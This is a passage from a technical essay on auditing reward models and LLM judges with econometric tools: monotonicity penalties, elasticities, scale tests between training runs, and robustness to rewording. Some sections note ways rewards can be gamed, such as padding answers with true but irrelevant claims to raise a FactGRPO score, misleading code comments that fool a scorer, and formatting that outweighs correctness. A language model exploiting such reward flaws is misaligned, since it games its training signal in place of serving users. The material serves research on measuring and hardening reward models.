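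| Correct behaviour | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Answer | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |

The harmlessness models preferred a refusal nearly every time, whether or not there was any danger. The helpfulness models rarely preferred one in either case. The combined models' results were between the two, and in both rows they were closer to those of the better specialist.

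Tanwar and Atanasova take the losses relative to the specialists as a sign that the two goals interfere. They also found that, among pairs that at least one specialist ranked correctly, the combined model was right on an average of 62 percent for harmlessness tasks and 57 percent for helpfulness tasks. That comparison is harsh. If one specialist always prefers refusal and the other always prefers an answer, one of them is right on every pair, so a single model could match the two together only by perfectly distinguishing safe requests from dangerous ones.

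Their evidence from inside the networks is more direct. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. Switching off these shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to either goal lowered it by at most 1.2. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the combined model. On harmlessness tasks, copying from one specialist usually had the opposite effect on accuracy to copying from the other. Helpfulness tasks showed almost no pattern, so the evidence that the goals compete for the same neurons comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

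None of these figures is an exchange rate. Accuracy on XSTest measures how often the combined model judged correctly, but not how much extra useful detail would outweigh a given risk. The combined models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialists', but this may simply reflect a smaller scale.

Measuring the rate would require a factorial design like the one described for errors and length. An auditor could score an answer about household chemicals on its own, with an added paragraph on removing stains, with an added sentence on which products give off toxic gas when mixed, and with both additions, then compare the four scores. The design works only when the useful part and the risky part are separate pieces of text. When a user asks for instructions to make a poison, the detail that makes an answer more helpful also makes it more harmful, so no edit can change one without the other.

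## Monotonicity: counting violations and training them away

An exchange rate of 400 words per error is misleading if an added error raises the score on some prompts. The Singapore networks showed a similar fault in some runs, predicting that people would become more likely to drive as driving got more expensive. Checking the direction of an effect is easier than estimating a rate, since it needs no numeraire and no division. Transport researchers have turned this check into a numerical score and trained networks to improve on it.

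### The share of cases with the right sign

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis: Enhancing behavioral regularity with gradient regularization*, call a model regular if a higher cost lowers the probability of choosing an option. For each traveller, they raise one cost slightly, hold the other inputs fixed, and divide the change in probability by the change in cost. The model's regularity is the share of travellers whose slope is below a threshold ε:

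regularity = (travellers with ΔP/Δcost < ε) / (all travellers)

Strong regularity sets ε at zero, so the probability has to fall as the cost rises. In practice, ε is slightly below zero so that rounding errors don't count as a response. Weak regularity uses a small positive ε, so travellers who do not react to the cost also pass. If seven slopes out of ten are clearly negative, two are zero and one is clearly positive, strong regularity is 0.7 and weak regularity is 0.9.

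Weak and strong regularity can differ widely. A TasteNet is a hybrid model in which a neural network maps a traveller's characteristics to the weights of an otherwise ordinary logit. One way to keep the cost weight from having the wrong sign is to set every wrong-signed value to zero. In Chicago, TasteNets with this rule had a weak regularity of 1.000 but an average strong regularity of only 0.426. They had no violations, but they gave more than half of the travellers a cost weight of zero.

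Neither measure considers the size of a response. A logit with a cost weight a hundred times too large would have a perfect score.

### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

Feng and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. The computer works it out in four steps:

1. For each traveller, differentiate every choice probability with respect to every input.
2. Compare each slope with its expected sign. The researchers specify a sign only where it is least controversial: people should become less likely to choose a mode as that mode gets costlier or slower.
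3. Multiply slopes with the wrong sign by one and all the others by zero. This is the mask.
4. Add up what is left, multiply it by a weight λ, and add the result to the loss.

Suppose three travellers have slopes of −0.02, +0.01 and −0.03 per dollar. The mask removes the two negative slopes, so the penalty is λ × 0.01, and training lowers the positive slope. Once every slope is negative, the penalty is zero.

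Computer scientists more often penalise the size of slopes by adding up their squares. Here the sum is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.0014, and 93 percent comes from the two correct slopes. Such a penalty mostly flattens responses that were already right. In Chicago, three versions of it lowered strong regularity from 0.888 to between 0.706 and 0.857.

The masked penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, unlike designs that guarantee the sign.

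### Results in Chicago and London

Feng and colleagues trained ten copies of each network on travel surveys from Chicago and London and ran three tests. The first used large samples of 10,000 trips, 7,000 of them for training, and the second used small samples with 800 training trips. In the third, the networks trained on cheaper trips and then predicted the most expensive fifth. The table gives average strong regularity for networks trained without the penalty and with the version of the penalty based on probability slopes. Fit is the log-likelihood on test trips, so a positive change is an improvement.

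| Test | City | Without penalty | With penalty | Change in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sample | Chicago | 0.888 | 0.990 | +0.6% |
| Large sample | London | 0.950 | 0.994 | +0.3% |
| Small sample | Chicago | 0.664 | 0.985 | +1.9% |
| Small sample | London | 0.904 | 0.999 | −1.9% |
| Costlier trips | Chicago | 0.317 | 0.857 | +8.3% |
| Costlier trips | London | 0.185 | 0.968 | +2.4% |

In the large Chicago sample, the penalty brought the network close to the logit's regularity of 0.998 without reducing its fit. Accuracy was 73.0 percent with the penalty and 72.9 percent without it, compared with 71.8 percent for the logit. A much heavier penalty did reduce the fit.

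The gain in the small samples averaged about 20 percentage points, but it was 32 points in Chicago and less than 10 in London, where the network had less room to improve. The penalty also made the ten copies more alike. In the small Chicago sample, the standard deviation of their strong regularity fell from 0.173 to 0.009.

The paper's summary says that fit in the small samples improved by about 1.7 percent, which matches the average improvement from the best version of the penalty in each city. In London, the best version penalised slopes of utility instead of probability and improved the fit by 1.5 percent. The version in the table made the London fit worse, so the summary is somewhat flattering.

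On trips more expensive than those in training, the average gain was about 65 points. (The London figures for this test are for the cost of public transport.) Without the penalty, the Chicago networks failed the strong test on 68 percent of these trips, yet they predicted 78.3 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 72.2 percent for the logit. A planner who chose the more accurate model would therefore pick the network, and for most of these trips would forecast either no response to a higher price or a response in the wrong direction.

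A regularity score also depends on what counts as a pass. The London network described earlier, which had the right signs on only 13.8 percent of trips, used data from the same survey. But a trip passed only if the signs for both time and cost were right, and the test checked utilities instead of probabilities.

### Penalties at artificial data points

Feng and colleagues compute their penalty at the trips in the training data, so it does not act directly on prices that nobody in the data faced. Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, add pairs of artificial trips that are identical except that the second has a slightly higher value of one attribute. They penalise the network whenever its prediction moves the wrong way between the two. The printed formula has its sign reversed and would penalise correct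 movements, but the text makes the intention clear. The artificial trips do not need a recorded choice, so the researchers can make as many pairs as they like, including pairs outside the range of the data.

The experiment used 7,778 choices from a 1998 Swiss survey about cars, trains and the Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train. It imposed 18 constraints, one for the effect of each of six attributes (the time and cost of each mode) on each of the three choice probabilities. On test data, the constraints lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points in the two kinds of network tested.

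This approach suits text better than the gradient penalty does because it needs only two versions of an answer, one with an error and one without. The pair needs no human label as long as everyone agrees that the error makes the answer worse.

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, instead compare a network's predictions with a straight line. For each training batch, they fit the line to the predictions as a function of one attribute. They then sort the cases by prediction and penalise the squared shortfall at each step where the prediction rises by less than the line does.

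The method can penalize a model that is already monotonic. Suppose a model predicts 0, 8 and 10 at attribute values of 0, 1 and 2. The predictions always rise, and the fitted line has a slope of 5. But the second increase is only 2, which is 3 less than the slope, so the penalty is 9. The method therefore counts diminishing returns as a violation. Sorting by prediction also mixes cases that differ in many other attributes, so the penalty does not isolate the effect of any one attribute.

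Salim and colleagues used networks to predict the number of ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of places in Chicago, rather than to model choices. With the best of five penalty weights, the squared error fell in 19 of 20 combinations of attribute and network, although they claim it fell in all 20. Much of this improvement may be luck. For one simple network, the error was 14.4 with no penalty, 12.3 at a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 at 0.4. When errors vary this much between weights, the best of five will usually beat a single baseline.

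### Which attributes of a text have a direction

For a reward model, the equivalent of regularity is the share of responses whose score falls when an auditor makes one attribute worse. This measure makes sense only if people agree on what counts as worse. For example, adding factual errors makes nearly any answer to a factual question worse, and so does answering a different question from the one the user asked.

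The best length for an answer lies somewhere in the middle and depends on the request, so a monotonicity test does not suit length. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The reward model gave its highest score to "Rome". Adding that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score, although the remark is true. Requiring scores to rise with length would count this as a violation, while requiring them to fall would fail a model for scoring a full essay above a one-line one. An auditor can instead write each answer at several lengths, check whether the score rises to a single peak and then falls, and compare the peak with the length that people prefer.

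The same model's score fell, as it should, when the researchers added an error by extending "Rome" to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, or to "Rome, also known as The City of Love".

### A procedure and a worked count

An auditor could test the effect of errors as follows:

1. Write down the expected direction and any exceptions before scoring anything. A false date in a short story, for example, is not an error.
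2. Collect correct responses and make a copy of each with one fact changed.
3. Score both versions under the same prompt.
4. Measure how much the score moves after edits that should not matter, such as writing "3 May" as "May 3", and use this to set a tolerance. It has to be in the model's own units, since doubling all the scores would double it.
5. Count how often the score falls by more than the tolerance, stays within it, or rises by more than it.
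6. Add a second error and a third, and repeat the count.

The invented results below use 200 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1 points. Each row compares a response with the version that has one fewer error.

| Error added | Score falls | Little change | Score rises | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 168 | 20 | 12 | 84% | 94% |
| Second | 150 | 36 | 14 | 75% | 93% |
| Third | 116 | 70 | 14 | 58% | 93% |

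Weak monotonicity hardly changes, but strong monotonicity drops because further errors increasingly leave the score unchanged. Training a language model on this score would do little to discourage a third error in a response that already contains two.

The 12 violations in the first row are 6 percent of the sample, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. Even if the auditor had found none, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. The auditor should read the 12 responses, since some edits may have accidentally improved the text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) similarly tests whether changes to prompts or responses cause a statistically significant drop in a reward model's performance.

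The choice of edits affects the result. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) placed errors at different points in responses of different lengths. Reward models' ability to detect an error depended on its position, so an auditor who always changes a date in the first sentence would miss the effect of position. Detection also depended on response length for models that write out their judgments, but less so for models that output only a score.

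Planted errors may also be too easy to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared a language model's natural wrong answers with those it gave when told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models had more trouble rejecting the natural ones. It would therefore help to build some pairs by taking a language model's own mistakes and correcting them with the smallest possible edit.

If a language model does the editing, the instructions should name one attribute to change and rule out other changes. A prompt in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, tells the model to make one attribute significantly worse, preserve everything else, and then check the result. Such instructions do not always work, as the double rewrites showed, so changing a single date by hand is safer.

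### When the score moves the wrong way

The clearest violation found so far is in Skywork-V2-8B, which, as described earlier, scored answers higher on average when they contained invented details.

A score can also go wrong by rewarding true claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward called FactGRPO, which depends on how many claims a response makes and how many of them have support. Its relevance term contributes so little that a true claim earns about the same reward whether or not it addresses the prompt. A language model can therefore raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements to a biography. FactGRPO is a formula, not a model trained on people's comparisons, so this example illustrates how a reward can fail but doesn't measure how often reward models do.

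### When removing the question changes little

A reward model's scores should depend on what the user asked. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with reward models that score solutions to maths problems. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then repeated the selection with the question deleted from the reward model's input, and again with a different question in its place. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of problems.

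| Solutions and scoring model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best of 16, small Skywork scorer | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, best of 16, larger Skywork scorer | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, best of 8, scorer of whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, best of 8, scorer of single steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

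Deleting the question reduced the gain from selecting solutions with the small Skywork scorer by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they answer the question. But the gain with the full input was only 2.1 points, so the scorer lost about a fifth of it. The two Llama scorers lost 29 and 23 percent of theirs.

When given a wrong question, both Llama scorers chose worse solutions than no selection would have given, and the larger Skywork scorer lost nearly all of its gain. Changing only the numbers in the question also shifted the scores a lot, especially on simple word problems. So these models do use the question when they have it. They can work without it partly because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, and because a solution without mistakes probably solves the right problem.

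These scorers learned from solutions marked right or wrong rather than from people's preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, also studied models trained on preferences. They replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The correlation between a model's average score for the responses to a prompt and the average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15. The prompt therefore matters a great deal to how these models score one prompt's responses against another's. It could matter less to how they rank responses to a single prompt, which is what Xu and colleagues measured.

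Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that comparison data leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, so if a preference model scores the same response under the right prompt and a wrong one, part of any difference may be arbitrary. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing a response that answers it with an equally good response to some other question. The constant then cancels, and the second response should score lower.

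A bigger penalty for a mismatch between prompt and response is not always better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used nine scoring models to pick the best 30 percent of responses from a large pool, and the model that penalised wrong prompts most did not choose the most helpful set.

### Does training on "y beats z" raise the score of y?

Researchers also use "monotonicity" for a property of the training method rather than the finished model. Suppose a developer retrains a model after adding one more comparison, in which a labeller preferred response y to response z. One might expect the new model to score y higher than the old one did.

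Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove something weaker: the gap between the scores of y and z grows. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many of its relatives. It assumes that the model starts at a strict local minimum of the loss and that the new comparison has a very small weight, ε. Then

change in gap ≈ ε × k × gᵀH⁻¹g

Here k is a positive number that measures how hard the loss pushes for a larger gap. The vector g lists how much the gap changes as each model parameter changes, and H describes how the loss curves around the minimum. The theorem assumes a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, so gᵀH⁻¹g is positive unless g is zero. The theorem does not cover IPO, an alternative loss that pulls the gap toward a fixed target, so adding a comparison can shrink a gap that is already larger than the target. The proof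 also does not apply when the loss is flat in some directions, as it can be in large networks.

Training on a comparison in which y is preferred can lower the score of y. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that has just two weights, so the cause is not the complexity of neural networks. The paper's example also works with the invented score used throughout, −1.2 per error and +0.3 per hundred words. Suppose y has one error and z has two, with 400 words each, so y scores 0 and z scores −1.2. A labeller prefers y, and training on that preference makes the weight on errors more negative, say −1.4. The gap between the scores grows from 1.2 to 1.4 as z falls to −1.6, but y falls to −0.2 because it contains an error too.

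Fageot and colleagues find such cases troubling and warn that people might misreport their preferences to avoid them. In this example, though, the model has learned correctly, because a correct response of the same length still scores 1.2 and should gain relative to y. The result would be harder to defend if the shared feature were bullet lists, with one in y and two in z. Then y would fall relative to responses without lists, although the labeller never compared y with such a response.

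For a reward model, a lower score for y matters only if y falls relative to other responses to the same prompt, because shifting all their scores by the same amount has no effect. A lower score matters more in direct preference optimisation, where the score depends on how likely the language model is to write the response. Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models this way and recorded the scores before and after each training step. The preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

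Fageot and colleagues also describe a class of linear models in which a response's score never falls after a labeller chooses it. One of these models scores an online video by adding a score for its channel to a score for the video itself. Most models lack this guarantee, even if they pass every sign test. The invented score, for example, falls with each added error in any response, yet the score of y still fell after a labeller chose y.

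## Elasticities, and whether they survive retraining and rewording

A sign test cannot tell a strong response from a weak one. Economists usually report the strength of a response as an elasticity.

### Deriving the elasticity

Suppose an option's utility is V = βx plus other terms, and S is the sum of exp(V) over the competing options. The logit formula gives P = exp(V) / (exp(V) + S), and differentiating with respect to x gives

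dP/dx = β × exp(V) × S / (exp(V) + S)² = β × P × (1 − P)

Multiplying by x / P turns this slope into a ratio of percentages:

elasticity = β × x × (1 − P)

If a train costs 10 dollars, the weight on the fare is −0.10 per dollar, and the probability of choosing the train is 0.4, then the elasticity is −0.10 × 10 × 0.6 = −0.6. A one percent rise in the fare therefore cuts the probability by about 0.6 percent. Raising the fare by 10 percent, to 11 dollars, lowers the probability to 0.376, a drop of 5.9 percent, which is close to the 6 percent implied by the elasticity.

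This elasticity depends on scale, as does that of the invented reward model. Doubling every weight lowers the probability to 0.31 and changes the elasticity to −1.38.

A second problem with using elasticities for text is that most attributes of a response have no natural zero. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for each point of politeness, and a response with a politeness rating of 3 out of 5 has an even chance of winning. Its elasticity is 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the raters had used a scale from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same response would have a rating of 2 and an elasticity of 0.5. Factual errors do have a natural zero, but they come in whole numbers, so a response with a few errors cannot have one percent more. A response with no errors has an elasticity of zero, however heavily the model penalises the first error.

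For text, the change in log-odds per unit is a better figure to report. The log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), equal the score gap between the two responses, so in the invented reward model one more error always lowers them by 1.2, which multiplies the odds by 0.30. The response's probability of winning falls by 27 percentage points if it started at 50 percent, and by 10 points if it started at 95 percent. The auditor still has to name the unit, such as one wrong date, and the figure still depends on the scale of the score.

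### Do two training runs differ in more than scale?

Imagine that a developer trains a reward model three times on the same comparisons, and an auditor estimates these weights from edited texts.

| Weight on | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factual error | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| A hundred extra words | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| One rude sentence | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Runs A and B differ only in scale, so 400 extra words offset an error in both. Run C has the same weights on errors and rudeness as B, but 1,200 extra words are needed to offset an error.

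Real estimates are noisy, so the auditor needs a test. Choice modellers use one that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published in 1993:

1. Fit a separate logit to each model's choices and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one logit to both sets of choices with shared weights, but multiply all the weights for the second model by a single factor, λ.
3. Double the loss in log-likelihood. With three attributes, the separate fits have six weights and the joint fit has three plus λ, so the auditor compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Above 5.99, the models differ in more than scale at the 5 percent level.
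4. If the models pass, fix λ at one and repeat with one degree of freedom. A result above 3.84 means that the scales differ.

Suppose the separate fits have a total log-likelihood of −1,152.5 and the joint fit has −1,153.6. Twice the drop is 2.2, so the data are compatible with coefficients that differ between the two runs only by a common scale factor, λ. If fixing λ at one lowers the log-likelihood to −1,171.2, twice the further drop is 35.2, and the runs clearly have different scales.

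The test suits judges that give only choices. A reward model gives exact scores, so an auditor who simulated choices from them could make even a tiny difference statistically significant by simulating more choices. A better method is to regress each model's score gaps on the attribute differences. Repeating the regressions on many resamples of the prompts, with the same resample used for both models each time, then shows how much the ratio of the two models' weights on each attribute varies. Between runs A and C, that ratio is 2 for errors and 0.67 for length.

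Reward models differ between training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs could give very different rewards to the responses of a language model in training. Improving a language model's score on one reward model did not always improve its score on another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models helped, and it helped more when they started from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in the random seed for the final training. An auditor who repeats only the final training will therefore probably underestimate the uncertainty. Even the more varied combinations did not eliminate the problem, because all the models shared some errors. These experiments compared rewards, so they do not show how much exchange rates vary between runs.

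### Reading a language model's logits as utilities

Rewording is easier to test than retraining, and most of the detailed evidence comes from language models that choose between options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models answer with a single letter. Before writing the letter, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. The softmax function divides the logits by a setting called temperature and turns them into probabilities. This is the formula for a random utility model, with the logit for "A" as the utility of option A and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling every logit.

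The options were investment portfolios with an expected return of 2 to 18 percent and a standard deviation, which measures risk, of 10 to 55 percent. The twelve models included seven whose logits anyone can read. For most of the others, the researchers estimated probabilities from repeated answers. They usually showed each pair in both orders and took half the difference in log-odds, which cancels any constant preference for one position. They then ran six diagnostics, each with a top score of 1:

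- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
- Reflexivity measures whether two identical portfolios get equal probabilities.
- Monotonicity requires a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to get the higher probability.
- Transitivity requires that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity requires the model to pass through indifference as a portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better.
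- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) measures whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third joins the menu that is worse than both.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other scores.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
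| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
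| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The rankings are fairly stable, but the strength of preference is not. Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of the six, although reflexivity is lower for eleven of the twelve models. They also describe 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The IIA scores are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scale of each model's log-odds. The index is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in log-odds when the third portfolio appears. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a change of only 17 percent. But one extra percentage point of return moves Gemma's log-odds about 38 times as far as Llama's. The third portfolio therefore shifts Gemma's preference by the equivalent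 of roughly 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's by 4.2. Llama has the best IIA score and Gemma the worst, but Llama is less stable relative to its sensitivity to return.

Position bias affects real choices, not only those between identical portfolios, where either answer leads to the same investment. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after the portfolios changed places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those designed to be nearly tied. An auditor learns most about an exchange rate from near-ties, so anyone who measures a pairwise judge's exchange rate should present both orders.

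### When the exchange rate itself moves

To measure the tradeoff between return and risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted

V = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

Here β measures risk aversion, and it comes from a ratio of two weights, so the scale cancels. It was positive for every model and ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. If a portfolio with an 8 percent return had its standard deviation raised from 10 to 20 percent, the return would have to rise by about 1 percentage point to compensate at the low end of that range, and by about 4.5 at the high end.

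The researchers then asked the seven open models the same questions in two other wordings, a compact list and a version with more neutral verbs. These are the estimates of β for four of the models.

| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

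Gemma's tradeoff hardly changed across the three wordings. Llama's fell by a factor of 60 with the compact wording, which left it almost indifferent to risk. Ministral was the most risk-averse of the twelve models in the original wording, but slightly less risk-averse than Gemma in the other two. Some of the apparent differences among models therefore come from the wording of a single prompt. Monotonicity stayed at 1.000 in all three wordings, so a sign test would not have detected these changes.

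Letting four of the models reason before answering increased position bias in all four, raised β in two and lowered it in two. A larger scale explains only part of the growth in bias. Llama 3.1 8B's response to return became about 5 times as strong, but its position bias became 15 times as strong.

Training worked better. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045, with extra penalties for position bias and for reacting to a dominated option. On new menus, their β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both targets fall just outside the 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors, contrary to what the paper reports, but the misses are tiny. Reflexivity rose above 0.98 in both copies. IIA rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the first and fell to 0.800 in the second. Buchanan and Foster trained and tested both copies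 in the same narrow setting, so the experiment does not show that the trained preference carries over to other decisions.

### What formatting does to the price of an hour

Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, studied smaller changes. He asked four open models to choose between products as a consumer would. In one question, flight A cost $200 and took five hours, and flight B cost $350 and took two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing it from 0.915 to 0.593. Repeating an unchanged question cannot reveal this sensitivity, because the model draws every answer from the same distribution.

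Log-odds can also show changes that are hard to see in probabilities. As Mohammadi added blank lines, Gemma 4 31B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight never exceeded one in a thousand, but its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19, so the highest odds were about 180 times the lowest.

When several edits act together, the effect of each depends on the others. Raising the price of flight A by $150 changed Muse Glimmer's log-odds by −3.25 in the original wording and by −2.50 after ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option". Mohammadi divides the joint effect using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. If the ten edits counted as a single change, there would be two orders, and the price rise's share would be the average of −3.25 and −2.50, or about −2.88. When the edits were counted separately,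 their shares, added up without regard to sign, exceeded that of the price rise on half of the 16 flight questions for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. For the two Gemma models, the price rise had the larger share on three quarters of the questions.

Because a Shapley value is an average, effects of opposite sign can cancel in it. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it came after the other nine edits. Its Shapley value was −0.08.

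Mohammadi also computed willingness to pay for an hour saved by regressing the log-odds on differences in price and travel time. He repeated the calculation for all 64 combinations of six formatting edits, such as adding a blank line, adding an extra space or replacing a comma with a semicolon. The table gives the results in dollars per hour.

| Model | Original format | Lowest of 64 | Highest of 64 |
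|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 60.85 | 54.88 | 85.52 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.59 | 52.33 | 59.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.94 | 48.50 | 54.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.83 | 45.97 | 55.19 |

For three of the models, the highest and lowest values across formats differed by 20 percent or less. For Muse Glimmer, the highest was 56 percent above the lowest.

All the original values are fairly close to 50 dollars an hour, and the study's design may explain why. Each flight cost either 200 or 350 dollars and took either two or five hours. A model that gave equal weight to "cheaper" and "faster", and ignored the amounts, would appear to value three hours at 150 dollars, or 50 dollars an hour. The same reasoning predicts 15 dollars a mile for the hotels in the study, where the estimates were 12 to 17 dollars, and 0.78 dollars a gigabyte for the phones, where they were 0.68 to 0.98 dollars. The models may therefore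 be responding to which option is better on each attribute rather than to how much better it is. A third price level would help to settle this. Similarly, in a test of a reward model, texts with zero, one and three errors would be more informative than texts with zero and one.

### Reward models under harmless edits

The evidence for reward models concerns rankings. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from the benchmark RewardBench and applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which response is better. These included adding spaces around punctuation, introducing typos, paraphrasing the text, and translating it into Spanish and back. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that name the better response. Accuracy dropped in both groups, sometimes below the 50 percent expected from guessing. *Robust Reward Modeling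 via Causal Rubrics* also reports large drops on the same tests from minor edits.

One of the edits added misleading comments to the computer code, with "# bad" after each line of the correct code and "# good" after each line of the incorrect code. This tests resistance to deception more than consistency.

Wu and colleagues' most informative edit swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's math problems. In the original benchmark, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. After the swap, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent. So for at least a fifth of the pairs, changing the format was enough to make the model prefer the wrong answer. The original benchmark could not measure this tradeoff between format and correctness, because the two always varied together.

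Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to them cannot reverse a ranking, so the edits must have changed the scores in some other way. The exchange rate between, say, errors and length may not have changed. An auditor could check by repeating the factorial design for errors and length in each wording and testing whether the weights agree up to a common scale.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. The table compares this model's accuracy, in percent, with that of one trained in the standard way.

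| Type of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, edited text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty cut the drop on difficult chat prompts from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety prompts, the model trained with the penalty was also less accurate on the edited text. A model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty, so a developer who trains for stability should also check that the score still falls when a response gets worse. The model trained with the penalty was still useful here, because language models that used it produced the better response in up to 59 percent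 of comparisons with those that used the standard one.

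## Do the judgments fit one scale? Cycles, adding up and added options

Because a reward model scores each response separately, it cannot rank three responses in a cycle, and its score gaps always add up. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by two, A leads C by three. Finding no cycles in a reward model confirms only that it gives one number per response. Tests for cycles and adding up are useful for pairwise judges, language models that state values in several formats, and the human choices behind a reward model.

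### The cycle-sum condition

Let gap(A, B) be the amount by which a judge prefers A to B. The gaps fit a single scale exactly when they sum to zero around every loop:

gap(A, B) + gap(B, C) + gap(C, A) = 0

If each response has a score, every score enters this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can give each response a score that fits the gaps. We set one response's score to zero and find every other score by adding up the gaps along a path from it. Any two paths to the same response form a loop, so both give the same score.

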